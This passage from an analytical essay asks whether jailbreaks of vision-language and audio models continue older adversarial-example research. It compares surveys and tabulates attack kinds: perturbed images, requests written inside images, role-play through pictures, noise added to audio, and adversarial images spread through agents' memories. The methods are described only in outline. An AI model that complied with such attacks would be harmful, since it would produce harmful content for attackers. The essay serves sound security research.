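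| Adversarial examples often transfer | Optimized jailbreak images mostly didn't | Mostly no |

The first four results would have helped anyone who built or tested a vision-language model in 2023. The third is especially useful because it concerns how researchers reason about evidence, so it applies to text and sound as well as images.

The fifth finding probably fails because of the substitute objective, a problem that an expert on classifiers could have recognized. Tramèr and colleagues had already found that badly chosen objectives made attacks on classifiers look weak. The failure is therefore not strong evidence against treating the attacks as a continuation of old results.

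More jailbreaks continue older work than some of the surveys imply. Ye and colleagues say that jailbreaks, unlike other attacks, often don't require adversarial perturbations. But of the 28 attacks on finished models that they list, they label 17 as jailbreaks, and 11 of those use methods that come from classifier research. Six rely on perturbations computed on the target model, and five on images prepared on another model.

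Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call adversarial attacks on vision-language models "fundamentally consistent" with those on smaller models, but say that researchers developed jailbreak methods specifically for large generative models. However, six of the 13 jailbreaks they compare use adversarial perturbations, so the distinction describes a jailbreak's purpose better than its method. They acknowledge that they define jailbreaks by purpose and the other categories by how the attacker manipulates the data.

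### The case for novelty

Someone who thinks the attacks are new can accept all of this and still point out that a classifier doesn't receive requests it could refuse. Whether a jailbreak succeeds depends on the model's safety training and how well that training carries over to images. Ilyas's theory of predictive features explains why a classifier mistakes a dog for a cat, but it doesn't obviously explain why a model would comply with a harmful request that it interprets correctly.

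Attacks that work through an image's meaning, such as FigStep, are a stronger argument that multimodal jailbreaks are something new. They work when the model perceives the image correctly, whereas attacks on classifiers work by making the model misperceive it.

Jailbreak images transfer poorly, even between models with the same encoder, which also suggests that the attacks are something new. However, optimized noise also failed to transfer between many older speech recognizers, so weak transfer is new compared with attacks on image classifiers but not with all earlier research on adversarial examples.

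Unlike ordinary classifiers, vision-language models can also retain information from earlier inputs. Ye and colleagues describe an attack in which an altered image makes a model include the attacker's instruction in its first reply. The reply stays in the conversation and affects later answers. Liu and colleagues describe a related attack on groups of AI agents, in which one compromised agent passes an adversarial image into the others' stored memories. The image is made with familiar methods, but the damage can spread because the agents store and exchange information.

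These cases are the strongest argument against relying on the older literature alone. A researcher could understand perturbation budgets thoroughly and still fail to test whether a model refuses a handwritten request, or whether a bad answer affects the rest of a conversation.

### Which attacks fit which case?

Text jailbreaks are another source of these attacks, so an attack can be new compared with everything done to image classifiers and still be familiar from text-only chatbots. Liu and colleagues report a study which found that text jailbreaks that work on language models are also likely to work on vision-language models, whatever image accompanies them.

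| Attack | Closest older work | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed image that causes a false description | Attacks on image classifiers | The output is free text |
| Perturbed image that causes a jailbreak | Attacks on image classifiers | The obstacle is safety training, and transfer is weak |
| Disguised harmful picture with a harmless question | Attacks on encoders | The image and text combine into a harmful request |
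| Forbidden request written in an image | Typographic attacks on CLIP and text jailbreaks | The model reads correctly but doesn't refuse |
| Ordinary picture that supplies a subject or role | Text jailbreaks | Part of the request is visual |
| Recording with computed noise | Attacks on speech recognition | The model can refuse |
| Spoken role-play or rewording | Text jailbreaks | The request arrives as sound |

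Attacks that make a model describe an image falsely are the clearest continuation of older results. The older research supplies the method, explains why the encoder is vulnerable and correctly predicts that the images often transfer to other models. Perturbed jailbreak images are only partly a continuation, because the same algorithms produce them but the failure also involves the language model's refusals. The same is true of computed noise in audio, though its closest precedents are attacks on speech recognition, which also transferred weakly.

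Attacks that use ordinary pictures and written requests are more plausibly new, but only when compared with attacks on classifiers. Compared with text jailbreaks, they often use an old strategy through a new input. Asking a model to play a villain shown in a picture is very similar to asking it to play one described in words. The difference is that a vision-language model's safety training on text may not carry over to images.

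*Jailbreak in Pieces* is the hardest attack to classify because it belongs to two lines of research. Its perturbation fools the encoder, as in an attack on a classifier, but the language model must also fail to refuse, so a survey has to explain both steps. The attack's place in both lines makes its six conflicting classifications less surprising.

### Why are the links so thin?

Lack of space may explain some of the missing discussion. Zhang and colleagues say that length limits kept them from covering every dataset and from showing every method in one of their diagrams. But length limits can't easily explain missing citations, since the survey has 388 references and another would add only one line.

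The surveys' selection rules explain little, because Jain and colleagues' rules exclude classifier studies from the main list but not from the background section, and Liu, Ye and their colleagues state no such rules.

Another possibility is that the authors came from other fields and didn't know the older research well. This is conjecture, and it doesn't fit Daizong Liu. Before the survey, he had worked on transferable attacks and defenses for 3D shape classifiers, and the survey cites that work. A better explanation may be that the survey concentrates on attacks and treats defenses briefly. Athalye's and Tramèr's papers are about whether defenses work, so an author looking for attack methods could easily leave them out.

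Survey authors may also take their history from recent attack papers instead of the older literature. This would fit the surveys' shared reliance on Qi and colleagues. It would also fit the fact that every survey includes the fast gradient sign method and PGD, but not every survey includes the studies of failed defenses. Attack papers have to name the algorithm they use but have less need to discuss why old defenses failed. Authors also have to justify a new survey, which is easier if they stress what earlier surveys missed rather than how much was already known. Both explanations are conjecture, though comparing the surveys' reference lists with those of the attack papers they describe could test the first.
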